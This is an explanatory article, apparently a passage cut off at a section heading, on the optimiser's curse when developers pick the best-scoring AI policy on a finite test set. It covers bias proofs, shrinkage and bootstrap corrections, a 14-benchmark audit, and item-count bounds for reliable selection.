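# The optimiser's curse in choosing AI policies on a finite evaluation set, and how to design held-out checks

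## Why the best observed score is too high

The optimiser's curse is the tendency of the option with the best estimate to turn out worse than its estimate. It arises when somebody estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the one that looks best. The effect appears even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to come first when its own error is favourable.

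Developers of AI systems often make this kind of choice. A team may run a dozen versions of an assistant, with different training, instructions or tools, on the same few hundred test tasks and ship the one with the highest score. Outsiders may never learn how many versions there were. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a platform for head-to-head comparisons and put out the best, a case that *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) takes as its reference point. Software can also make the choice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language-model systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of tasks. Taking the top score from a public leaderboard is the same kind of selection. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500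 software-engineering tasks, *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck adds 0.9 percentage points to the score of the two tied leaders.

### Policies, items and two kinds of score

A policy is one fixed, deployable combination of an AI system's weights, prompt, tools and settings. Rewording the prompt makes a new policy, even if the weights stay the same. Xu and colleagues also count leaderboard entries this way, so a "model" includes any surrounding agent software. An item is one test task and its scoring rule. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

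Every policy has two scores. Its true score is its expected score over the whole distribution that supplies the items, which for a customer-service assistant might be all the requests that a certain kind of customer would send. Nobody can observe the true score directly, so developers rely on the observed score, which is the policy's mean score on the items used. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, covers statistical models for AI evaluation and makes the same distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

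The optimiser's curse arises when a developer uses the highest score to estimate performance on untested items. If the developer cared only about the questions in the evaluation set, and the systems answered them the same way every time, the highest score would not overstate performance.

In symbols, let s(k, i) be the score of policy k on item i. The true score of policy k is

μ(k) = E[s(k, i)],

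where E is the average over items from the distribution, and over any randomness in the policy's own output. With N items, the observed score is

M(k) = [s(k, 1) + s(k, 2) + … + s(k, N)] / N.

The developer wants the policy with the largest μ(k) but cannot observe μ, so they choose the one with the largest M(k).

Researchers in stochastic programming, the branch of optimisation that deals with decisions under uncertainty, call this substitution sample-average approximation (SAA). They replace an expected objective with its mean over a sample and optimise that mean. In *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, Kleywegt and Shapiro analyse this method for a finite list of candidates, which is the developer's situation. They call the problem with the expectation the "true" problem and the one with the sample mean the SAA problem. This literature usually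 minimises a cost, so its optimistic answers are too low. The signs flip for scores, where higher is better, so the optimistic answers are too high.

### The proof, and what the optimiser cannot see

If the items are a fair random draw, each M(k) is an unbiased estimate of μ(k), meaning that its average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn is exactly μ(k). The bias comes from selecting the largest M(k).

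Take any policy j on the list. On every possible test set the best observed score is at least as high as j's observed score, so the averages over test sets stand in the same order:

E[max M] ≥ E[M(j)] = μ(j).

This is true of every j, including the policy with the highest true score, and so

E[max M] ≥ max μ.

The expected best observed score is at least the best true score. This holds whenever each policy's average score is unbiased, even if the policies or the evaluation items are not independent. Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) give the cost-minimising version in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*.

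Mak and colleagues explain the result by saying that the optimiser has "inside information". A policy's true score depends on everything the distribution can produce, but the optimiser chooses using only the cases in the sample, so it can pick whichever policy happens to suit them. Suppose, as an artificial example, that half of all items are arithmetic and half are translation. Policy A passes all the arithmetic and fails all the translation, and policy B does the reverse, so both have a true score of 50%. If the test set is a single item, one of the two policies always passes it, so the best observed score is always 100%. With two items, the best score is 100% when both come from the same subject and 50% when they do not, for an average of 75%. With four items, the average is about 69%. A larger sample tends to represent the distribution better, which leaves less room to exploit what is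 missing. Mak and colleagues also proved that, in general, an extra item never makes the expected bias larger.

So far the comparison is between the best observed score and the best true score. A developer who is about to ship the winner will care more about the winner's own true score, and for that the argument needs one more step, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out compactly. Call the winner w and the truly best policy b. Then

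M(w) − μ(w) ≥ M(w) − μ(b) ≥ M(b) − μ(b).

The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher true score than b, and the second holds because no policy has a higher observed score than w. The last expression averages zero over possible test sets because b does not depend on the test set. So the first expression, the winner's observed score minus its true score, averages zero or more.

The score of any policy named before the test, such as policy 7, is unbiased. The winner's score is too high on average because errors in the scores help determine which policy wins, though a particular winner may have been unlucky and still come first. Adding test items makes overestimates smaller but not rare. The probability of an over-optimistic result does not vanish as the sample grows, according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023).

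### Three options worth nothing

The term "optimiser's curse" comes from decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of several options, such as ways to develop an oil field, and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) begins with a very simple case. Three options all have a true value of zero, and the analyst's estimate of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so each estimate is unbiased. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the option's true value is zero. The same holds at any scale, so for any three equally good options with errors of this kind, the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates.

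The bias depends partly on the errors being independent. Smith and Winkler show this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with even odds. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an estimate that is too high. If the two errors always agree, the chosen estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the bias disappears. An error that all the options share shifts every estimate equally, so it cannot help one of them win. AI policies evaluated on the same items share some of their error, because an unusually easy test set raises all their scores.

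Smith and Winkler's forerunners include Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who wrote about competitive bidding in 1971, and K. C. Brown, who wrote about the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects in 1974. The bidding problem is called the winner's curse. The contractor who bids lowest for a job is probably the one who most underestimated its cost. Work on language models tends to use that name even when there is no auction and a single developer makes all the choices. Researchers in stochastic programming, which goes back to the 1950s, reached the same inequality while studying how far to trust solutions to sampled versions of problems that were too large to solve exactly.

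In machine learning, this bias is called overfitting. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) makes the connection explicit and derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which also underlies the proof above. Training a model by minimising its average error on a data set is an SAA problem in which every possible setting of the weights is a candidate. The optimised sample mean is the training loss, and a test on new data estimates the resulting model's expected loss. People who would never report a training loss as a model's performance do sometimes report the best of twenty validation scores, perhaps because choosing among twenty finished policies does not feel like training. But that choice differs from training only in the number of candidates and how the search goes through them.

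### A wrong number and a harmless choice

Trusting the top score can hurt a developer in two ways that are easy to confuse. Inflation is the winner's observed score minus its true score, and it measures how far the developer misjudges the policy. The optimality gap is the best true score among the candidates minus the winner's true score, and it measures how much the developer loses by passing over a better policy. The true score can't be observed, so Hu and Tang measure inflation using accuracy on held-out items, which did not influence the choice, in its place.

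The two are linked by simple arithmetic:

M(w) − μ(w) = [M(w) − μ(b)] + [μ(b) − μ(w)].

The left side is the inflation. The last bracket is the optimality gap, which is never negative, and the proof above shows that the bracket before it averages zero or more. So the average inflation is always at least as large as the average optimality gap. But large inflation doesn't imply a large gap. In the example of the three worthless options, the inflation is 0.85 and the gap is zero, because no option was better than the one chosen.

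When the candidates are nearly equal, the choice between them is unreliable but hardly matters, and the winning score is at its most inflated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their 2006 paper, recomputed the case where three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The 2006 paper's disappointment figures were too small for every Δ above zero. With Δ at 0.2, the analyst picks the best option only 42% of the time. A wrong pick is at most 0.4 worse than the best option, so the average loss in true value is at most about 0.23, while the winning estimate is inflated by 0.84 on average. With Δ at 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the inflation is 0.54. With Δ at 3, the best option nearly always wins and the inflation is only 0.07.

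Equal candidates are the worst case more generally. When one model is clearly better than the others, chance has less influence on which model scores highest. For K models scored on one shared validation set, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* that differences in true score can only reduce the expected amount by which the best observed score exceeds the best true score.

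Suppose a developer has 20 policies, each with a true pass rate of 70%, and scores them all on the same 500 items. The developer will deploy a policy only if its true pass rate meets the release threshold of 72%. None of the 20 does, but the developer doesn't know this because only the observed scores are visible.

A policy with a true pass rate of 70% passes 350 of the 500 items on average. The standard deviation of its observed score is about 2 percentage points, so it scores 72% or higher (at least 360 passes) on roughly 18% of test sets. With 20 such policies whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one scores 72% or higher is about 98%, and the best score is typically around 74%. Testing the policies on the same items makes their errors partly correlated, which lowers the 98%, but the correlation would have to be very strong to bring it near 18%.

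Choosing among the 20 policies does no harm, because they are all equally good and the optimality gap is zero on every test set. Andrew Gelman makes the general point in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the optimiser isn't making bad decisions, but a naive estimate of what those decisions are worth will be too optimistic. That might be tolerable if the developer had to pick a policy whatever its score. Here, though, the developer compares the inflated score with the 72% threshold and releases a policy whose true score is two points below it. A single policy chosen before the test would have passed about 18% of the time. If errors are independent, testing 20 and taking the best raises that to 98%.

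## Estimating and correcting the luck in a winning score

A developer can estimate the inflation before running a single evaluation. The easiest case is a list of K policies that all have the same true pass rate p and whose errors are independent. From one test set to another, each policy's observed score varies with a standard deviation of

SE = √[p(1 − p)/N],

which is its standard error. The policies differ only in their errors, so the one with the largest error wins, and

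expected inflation ≈ SE × e(K),

where e(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. In the example of 20 policies with a true pass rate of 70% and 500 items, SE is 2.05 percentage points and e(20) is 1.87. The expected inflation is therefore 3.8 points.

Ben-Haim derives the multiplier e(K) from the distribution of the maximum of K independent draws. If one draw falls below some value v with probability F(v), then all K draws, and therefore their maximum, fall below v with probability F(v)^K. The mean of the maximum is e(K).

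If the true scores differ, the policy with the largest error may not win. But the winner's error cannot exceed the largest error on the list, so the formula still gives an upper limit when the policies have similar standard errors.

### Policies that share their items

Policies that answer the same items rarely have independent errors. Suppose the scores of any two policies have a correlation of ρ across test sets. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part peculiar to the policy, with the rest. Only the peculiar part can help a policy win, so only that part adds to the inflation:

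expected inflation ≈ SE × √(1 − ρ) × e(K).

If ρ is 0.6, the 3.8 points of inflation in the example fall to 2.4. If ρ is 0.95, as it might be for twenty light rewordings of one prompt, they fall to 0.9. Negative correlation makes the inflation larger.

| Number of policies | e(K) | Inflation with independent errors (points) | Inflation with correlation 0.6 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
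| 5 | 1.16 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The table assumes 500 items and a true pass rate of 70% for every policy. The inflation more than triples from 2 policies to 20, but grows by less than 75% from 20 to 1,000, so a developer who has lost count of the candidates can still get a usable estimate of the inflation from a rough guess at their number.

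The correlation is easy to get from the item results. If d is the share of items that one of two equally good policies passes and the other fails, then SE × √(1 − ρ) equals √[d/(2N)], which the developer can put straight into the formula. In the example, independent policies would disagree on 42% of the items, and policies with a correlation of 0.6 on about 17%.

Correlation also lowers the chance of releasing an inadequate policy. In the example, a correlation of 0.6 cuts the chance that at least one of the 20 inadequate policies reaches the 72% threshold from 98% to about 62%. That is still more than three times the 18% chance for a single policy chosen in advance.

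### How fast the bias falls as items are added

When several policies tie for the best true score, four times as many items should halve the inflation, because the standard error is proportional to 1/√N. The inflation falls much faster when one policy is clearly best.

This follows from a limit theorem that Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan explain in *Monte Carlo Sampling-Based Methods for Stochastic Optimization* (2014), a survey of SAA and related methods. As N grows, the difference between the best observed score and the best true score, multiplied by √N, behaves like the maximum of normal errors, one for each candidate exactly tied for best. If only one candidate is best, the maximum is a single error with a mean of zero, and the bias shrinks faster than 1/√N. If two or more are tied, the maximum usually has a positive mean, and then the bias can't shrink any faster than 1/√N.

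For a finite list with a single best candidate, the probability of choosing any other candidate falls exponentially as N grows. Because pass/fail scores lie between 0 and 1, a mistaken choice can add only a limited amount to the bias, so the bias also falls exponentially.

Continuous choices can behave differently again, and the survey's main example is the newsvendor problem. A seller buys stock at cost c before knowing the day's demand, sells it at price r, and gets a salvage value v for anything left over. The best order depends on the ratio γ = (r − c)/(r − v): the seller should order enough to cover demand on a fraction γ of days. If demand is uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller picks the order that would have been cheapest over N sampled days, then the cost of that order in the sample is too low on average by

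γ(1 − γ) / [2(N + 1)],

in units where r − v equals 1. With γ at 0.2, the bias is 0.0008 for 100 days and 0.0002 for 400. Four times the data cuts it to about a quarter, where tied policies would only get a half. There are infinitely many orders close to the best one and nearly as good, which might seem to leave plenty of room for luck. But nearby orders give almost the same result every day, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated and luck can barely separate them. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan add that other problems have still other rates, all at least as fast as 1/√N.

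AI policies are usually closer to the tied case. Xu and colleagues give an example of two policies with independent results on 500 items. With true pass rates of 50% and 50.5%, the worse policy wins 43.4% of the time and the inflation is 1.25 points, almost the same as for an exact tie. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the inflation is less than 0.01 points. In theory, the faster rate eventually applies to the half-point gap too, but a developer would need about 80,000 items, more than most could afford, just to make that gap twice the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores.

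Xu and colleagues use the 1/√N rate to estimate how many items a benchmark needs. They write the winner's inflation as δ/√N, where δ depends on how many models are nearly tied and how their results correlate. On SWE-bench Verified, they estimate δ at about 25 points. With the same models and kind of task, the benchmark would need about 630 items to keep the expected inflation to one point, 2,500 for half a point and 63,000 for a tenth of a point. The number of items needed to reduce the bias grows quickly, which is one reason to try correcting the score instead.

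### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the scores, the analyst describes how the true values are likely to be spread. This is the prior distribution. The analyst then combines it with each estimate, in proportion to how precise the estimate is, and ranks the options by the resulting averages, called posterior means. In the simplest version, where everything is normal, the corrected score is

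m + w × (M − m), with w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here M is the observed score, m is the mean of the prior, and τ is the standard deviation of the true scores around m. The correction moves a noisy score most of the way to m but a precise score only a small part of the way.

Using the posterior mean removes the curse if the prior is right. A developer who has seen the results knows the observed score and wants the average true score of policies that score that high, which is the posterior mean. An unbiased score, by contrast, is right on average for a policy with a given true score. The developer chooses on the basis of the scores, and the posterior mean already takes those into account, so choosing the policy with the highest posterior mean introduces no further bias.

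If every score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the winner's score but leaves the ranking alone. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage can change which policy ranks first. Suppose the true pass rates of a certain kind of policy have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer tests policy A on 2,000 items and it scores 74%. Policy B is expensive to run, so the developer tests it on only 100 items, and it scores 77%. The standard errors are about 1.0 points for A and 4.6 for B, which makes w about 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B. The corrected scores are 73.6% for A and 72.1% for B, so A is the better choice even though B scored higher on the test.

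Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get the prior from somewhere. One answer is to estimate it from the scores themselves, which is called empirical Bayes. The observed scores vary partly because the policies differ and partly because of noise, so subtracting the noise variance from the total variance leaves an estimate of τ².

A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about Smith and Winkler's method, made up an example of how this can work. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with an estimate of their contents. The first label reads 50 and is exact. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels include errors that the commenter produced by rolling two 20-sided dice and taking the difference. Those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who trusts the labels would take the box marked 60. But the nine labels have a variance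 of about 71.5, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so hardly any of the variation can come from the coins. The estimate of w is therefore 0.07, which lowers the estimate of 60 to 49.4, slightly below the exact 50.

In the running example of 20 equal policies, the same calculation should attribute all the variation to noise and pull every score back to about 70%. It won't always do so, because 20 scores give only a rough estimate of a variance. With independent errors, the scores vary more than expected in slightly under half of test sets, and the method then removes only part of the winner's lead, even though all of it is luck. If the policies are tested on the same items, the developer should subtract only the noise specific to each policy, because subtracting the full SE² would make real differences look smaller than they are.

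More elaborate versions let the amount of shrinkage vary. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a model for collections of experiments where the prior variance combines a scale common to all of them with a separate factor for each. The estimate for an experiment with an unusual result then doesn't have to shrink as much as the others.

Ben-Haim also describes a way to choose without a prior. The decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option whose estimate could be most wrong while still meeting it. With the 72% threshold, and with error measured in standard errors, policy A's score could be 1.95 standard errors too high and the policy would still pass, compared with 1.09 for policy B. This rule therefore also prefers A, but it doesn't give the developer a corrected score to report.

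### Correcting a continuous choice

Sometimes a developer tunes continuous values, as the newsvendor does, rather than picking from a list. For example, they might tune the weights that combine several graders' scores, using a smooth measure of loss. Iyengar and colleagues designed the Optimizer's Information Criterion for such problems. It generalises Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models and which penalises a model for each parameter it fits.

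Each data point pulls the fitted parameters towards values that fit it better, which lowers the cost measured on that point. The analyst can estimate the average effect from derivatives of the cost and an estimate of each point's influence on the parameters, then add it back to the measured cost. This correction removes the leading part of the bias, which is proportional to 1/N in these smooth problems.

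The usual alternative is cross-validation, where the analyst fits on part of the data, tests on the rest and repeats this with different splits. Leaving out one data point at a time is accurate but means solving the problem again for each data point. With only a few large splits, each fit uses noticeably less data, so the result is too pessimistic. The criterion requires solving the problem only once. Iyengar and colleagues tested it by choosing how cautious to make the optimisation of a 40-asset portfolio with 100 observations. The plain sample average underestimated the costs, and five-fold cross-validation overestimated them. Their criterion followed the true costs closely enough to find the best setting.

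To use the criterion, the analyst has to know the cost function and how the solution depends on the data, and both have to be smooth enough to analyse. A list of 20 finished policies provides no smooth function to differentiate. The bias when choosing from such a list also comes mostly from ties, so it shrinks more slowly than the 1/N term that the criterion removes.

### Re-running the contest on resampled items

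For a finite list, Xu and colleagues use a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data already in hand. It needs neither a prior nor derivatives, but it does need every policy's score on every item. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per item and one column per policy.
2. Draw m rows at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N. The default is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, so 268 rows for 500 items. Each row keeps the scores of all the policies together, which preserves the correlation between them.
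3. Find the policy with the best mean on the drawn rows. Subtract its mean on the full table from its mean on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full one, and subtract the result from the leader's score.

In each round, the full table stands in for the true distribution and the drawn rows for the test set. The developer knows each policy's mean on the full table, so they can measure the winner's luck in that round directly.

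Drawing fewer than N rows matters because of near ties. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one leads by a point through luck. With samples of N rows, the lucky policy would win more than its share of rounds, and the procedure would understate the luck. Smaller samples are noisier, so the tied policies swap places more often. Xu and colleagues prove that, for groups of exactly tied models separated by real gaps, the correction removes the part of the bias that shrinks like 1/√N.

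Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, there was almost no inflation to remove, but the default correction still subtracted 0.18 points on average. With m set to N^0.6, it subtracted 0.82. In the near tie between 50% and 50.5%, the smaller sample left 0.05 points of inflation, compared with 0.22 for the default. No known rule picks the right m for every case. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, any exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 gave nearly the same accuracy when the models were close together but not tied. When the models were widely spread, exponents of 0.7 or more were best.

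The amount subtracted from a policy's score depends only on its rank, so whichever policy comes first gets the first-place adjustment. Each corrected score estimates how good the policies that finish in that place are on average. Xu and colleagues keep the original order when they report the corrected scores.

### An audit of 14 benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied this method to 14 benchmarks from five families, covering software engineering, customer service, instruction following and the quality of chatbot responses as rated by a judge model. They used public snapshots dated between August 2024 and April 2026, and drew 5,000 resamples for each benchmark with the default m.

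They also used the resamples to measure how stable each model's rank is. For each model, they recorded the range of ranks that contains the middle 80% of its results, then grouped neighbouring models into a tier if all their ranges had at least one rank in common.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Top score (%) | Corrected top score (%) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
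| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranges from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, and it exceeds one point on seven of them. The two largest corrections are on benchmarks with only 50 items. Tau2 Telecom has only 114 items, but its correction is just 0.18 points because one model is well ahead. Only two benchmarks have a single model in the leading tier.

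SWE-bench Verified had two leaders tied at 79.2%. The correction is 1.12 points for first place and smaller for second, and the audit's figure of 0.90 is the average of the two. The leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the next model in 26.4%. Corrections of this size matter for claims of progress because the benchmark's top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation.

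The formula for independent, equal policies would have given an inflation of about 3 points for thirteen models with a true pass rate near 79% on 500 items, nearly three times the estimate for first place. Luck plays a smaller role here because the models tend to solve and fail the same issues and aren't all exactly equal. A developer who has the item results should therefore prefer the bootstrap, and use the formula for planning or when only the final scores are available.

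The size of the leading tier depends on how much of the resampled ranks the ranges cover, which is a matter of convention. On SWE-bench Verified, the tier grows from 13 models at 80% coverage to 15 at 90% and 29 at 99%. The corrections to the scores also depend on m. On all 14 benchmarks, the default exponent gives the smallest correction of any exponent from 0.4 to 0.9. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, an exponent of 0.4 would give a correction of 1.91 points instead of 1.12.

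Nobody knows the true scores of these models, so Xu and colleagues tested the method by splitting each benchmark in half at random. They ranked the models on one half, calculated the correction from that half alone, and then scored the winner on the other half. They did this 200 times for each benchmark and took the absolute value of the mean error for first place. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, this was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after, a reduction of 69.5%. The errors would be smaller on the full benchmarks, which have twice as many items.

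The results vary by benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified the mean error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, so much of the inflation remained. On Tau2 Airline the method subtracted 5.94 points when the measured error was 4.35, turning an overestimate into an underestimate. The last two benchmarks have only 25 items in each half, and the correction seems least dependable on such small sets, where inflation tends to be largest.

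Xu and colleagues also compared several corrections on 100 artificial benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The uncorrected winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. Their method reduced this error to 0.21 points, and an ordinary bootstrap with N rows reduced it to 0.46. A method that repeatedly splits the items in half, measures the drop in the winner's score and rescales that drop reduced it to 0.06. An empirical Bayes correction did worst, leaving 1.10. It ignored the correlation between models and fitted one prior to all 173. A list that long includes many weak systems, so the prior is probably very broad and barely shrinks the top scores. Shrinkage might do better with a prior fitted only to the models near the top.

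A correction that works on average can still be well off for a particular winner. In the same simulation, the typical error (root mean squared error) of the winner's score was 1.97 points without correction and 1.55 with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, the lowest of the methods tested. Splitting the items removed more of the bias, but its adjustments varied more from one benchmark to the next, and its typical error was 1.64. Most of the remaining error is ordinary sampling noise, which no reanalysis of the same items can remove. A corrected score half a point above the release threshold is therefore only weak evidence that the policy's true score is above it.

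### Assumptions about the items and the candidates

Xu and colleagues' method treats the items as independent draws from the distribution that the developer cares about. Real items often come in groups, such as issues from the same code repository, and the same model may do better across a whole group. When Xu and colleagues allowed items from the same repository to vary together on SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, although the leading tier shrank from 13 models to 4. On Tau2 Telecom, grouping the items by three types of issue raised the correction from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Three groups are too few to say which figure is right, but the result shows that 114 items can hold much less information than 114 independent items would.

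The audit also takes the recorded answers and the judges' grades as given, so it does not measure how much rerunning the models or the judges would change the scores.

The table must include every candidate that could have won. If a developer tests 20 equally good policies, deletes the 15 that scored lowest and runs the bootstrap on the other five, the correction will be roughly the one for five candidates. In the running example with independent errors, that correction is 2.4 points, but the actual inflation is 3.8. Public leaderboards have the same problem if companies submit only the best of many private variants, because outsiders can't resample scores they have never seen.

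These corrections also cannot remove the effect of contamination, where test items or their answers are in a model's training data. A contaminated model does better on the leaked items than it would on new ones, and because it does so in every resample of those items, the bootstrap cannot separate this advantage from ability. Adaptive submissions cause a similar problem. If a developer studies the results of one entry and builds the next to do better on the same items, the test results affect how the candidates are built as well as which one is chosen, and the calculation corrects only for the choice. Xu and colleagues list contamination, adaptive submissions and selective reporting as possible sources of further bias. A developer who suspects any of them needs a score on held-out items.

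## How many items a selection needs, and whether a better policy was missed

A developer can use a corrected score to estimate how good the winner is, but not to tell whether another policy on the list was better. The loss from choosing the wrong policy is called the optimality gap. A developer can limit this gap in advance by using enough items, or estimate it afterwards from new scores. Researchers in stochastic programming have developed methods for both.

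### Why a good policy eventually wins

For a finite list of policies, SAA is consistent, meaning that the chance of choosing a bad policy goes to zero as the number of items grows. A policy is bad if its true score is more than ε below the best, where ε is the largest shortfall the developer will accept. Let Δ be the gap between the best true score and the highest true score among the bad policies.

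Kleywegt and Shapiro prove consistency from the law of large numbers. As the number of items grows, each policy's observed score approaches its true score, and because the list of policies is finite, the largest error also goes to zero. Once every error is smaller than Δ/2, the best policy's observed score is above the midpoint between its true score and that of the nearest unacceptable policy. Every unacceptable policy's observed score is below that midpoint, so none of them can be selected.

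Acceptable policies can keep changing rank however large the sample gets. Homem-de-Mello and Bayraksan show this with a version of the newsvendor problem where demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 and every order from 2 to 3 is optimal. With samples of 10, 30, 90 and 270 days, the best order in the sample was 2, 3, 3 and 2. All four choices were optimal, although the expected profit estimated from the 30-day sample was 2.50 and the true value was 1.50. Choosing a good order therefore took far fewer days of data than predicting its profit accurately.

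Kleywegt and Shapiro also prove that the probability of choosing an unacceptable policy falls exponentially with the number of items. For a bad policy to win, an average over N items has to be wrong by a fixed amount, and the chance of that shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each additional item. The factor depends on Δ and on how noisy the scores are. The chance falls faster when the nearest unacceptable policy is well below the tolerance than when it only just misses it. Kleywegt and Shapiro regard the result as mainly theoretical because the developer doesn't know Δ before the test. But Δ is always larger than ε, so a developer can plan for the worst case by using ε instead.

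### Counting the items

The simplest calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. For a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the mean over N items misses its true value by t or more is at most 2exp(−2Nt²). If no policy's score misses by as much as ε/2, the winner must be within ε of the best. The chance that at least one of K policies misses by that much is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which is called a union bound and holds however the errors are correlated. With t = ε/2, the sum is 2K exp(−Nε²/2). Setting it equal to an acceptable error probability α gives

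N ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2K/α).

For 20 policies, a tolerance of 2 points and a 5% chance of error, this comes to about 33,000 items.

That figure is so high partly because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the scores, not their variance. The calculation also leaves out the error that the policies share. The choice between two policies depends on the paired difference, which is the difference between their scores on the same item. Shapiro (2003) notes in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming* that, for two candidates, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so a shared sample can make the comparison much more precise.

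Let σ² be the variance of the paired difference. For two policies with true pass rates near 70% and a correlation of 0.6, it is 2 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.168. A policy that is at least ε worse than the best can beat it only if the mean paired difference is wrong by ε or more. If that mean is roughly normal, the probability is at most exp(−Nε²/2σ²). Fewer than K policies can make this mistake, so a union bound gives

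N ≥ (2σ²/ε²) × ln(K/α).

The selection now needs about 5,000 items. If the errors were independent, σ² would be 0.42 and the selection would need about 12,600, so pairing accounts for a large part of the reduction.

Shapiro gives the same formula with a 3 where the normal approximation has a 2, presumably to allow for averages that aren't quite normally distributed. In the example, this raises the number of items needed to about 7,500. Shapiro's version also replaces ε with ε − δ, where δ is how far below the top observed score the chosen policy is allowed to be. If a developer picks a cheaper policy that scored one point less than the leader, but still wants a true score within two points of the best, the effective tolerance is one point, which requires four times as many items.

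Shapiro considers the bound too conservative for practical calculations. Suppose 19 policies are each exactly 2 points worse than the best. With 5,000 items, the chance that any of them scores highest is no more than about 0.5% under the normal approximation. About 3,300 items would be enough to keep that chance within the 5% the developer allowed. The formula gives a larger number because its exponential expression overstates the tail of a normal distribution.

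The formula is still useful for seeing what affects the number of items needed. The table uses the version with the constant 2, a correlation of 0.6 and a 5% chance of error.

| Number of policies | Tolerance of 5 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 800 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 81,000 |
| 200 | 1,100 | 7,000 | 28,000 | 111,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 8,900 | 36,000 | 142,000 |

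Each policy added to the list could win by luck, but the chance that it does falls exponentially with the number of items, N, so a relatively small increase in N makes up for many more policies. At a tolerance of 2 points, a list ten times as long needs only about 1,900 more items. Ten on/off settings produce 1,024 policies, and an eleventh doubles the list but adds only about 580 items to the requirement.

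A tight tolerance requires far more items because the noise in a paired difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of items. Before collecting 81,000 items, a developer should consider how much half a point matters, since choosing the worse of two policies that are half a point apart loses only that half point.

Under the normal approximation, the 500 items in the running example guarantee only that the winner is within about 5 points of the best policy, at 95% confidence. The average optimality gap is smaller, because it can't exceed the average inflation, which is at most about 2.4 points for 20 policies with this correlation.

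A developer can also reduce the number of runs by not testing every policy on every item. Kleywegt and Shapiro used a two-stage procedure to make the final choice in their experiments. The first stage drops candidates that are clearly behind, and the second uses the variances from the first to decide how much more data the remaining ones need. The procedure guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the final choice is within a chosen tolerance of the best candidate. Running 20 policies on 5,000 items takes 100,000 runs. If 15 of them are dropped after 1,000 items and the other 5 run on the remaining 4,000, the total is 40,000.

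### Near-optimal choices come early

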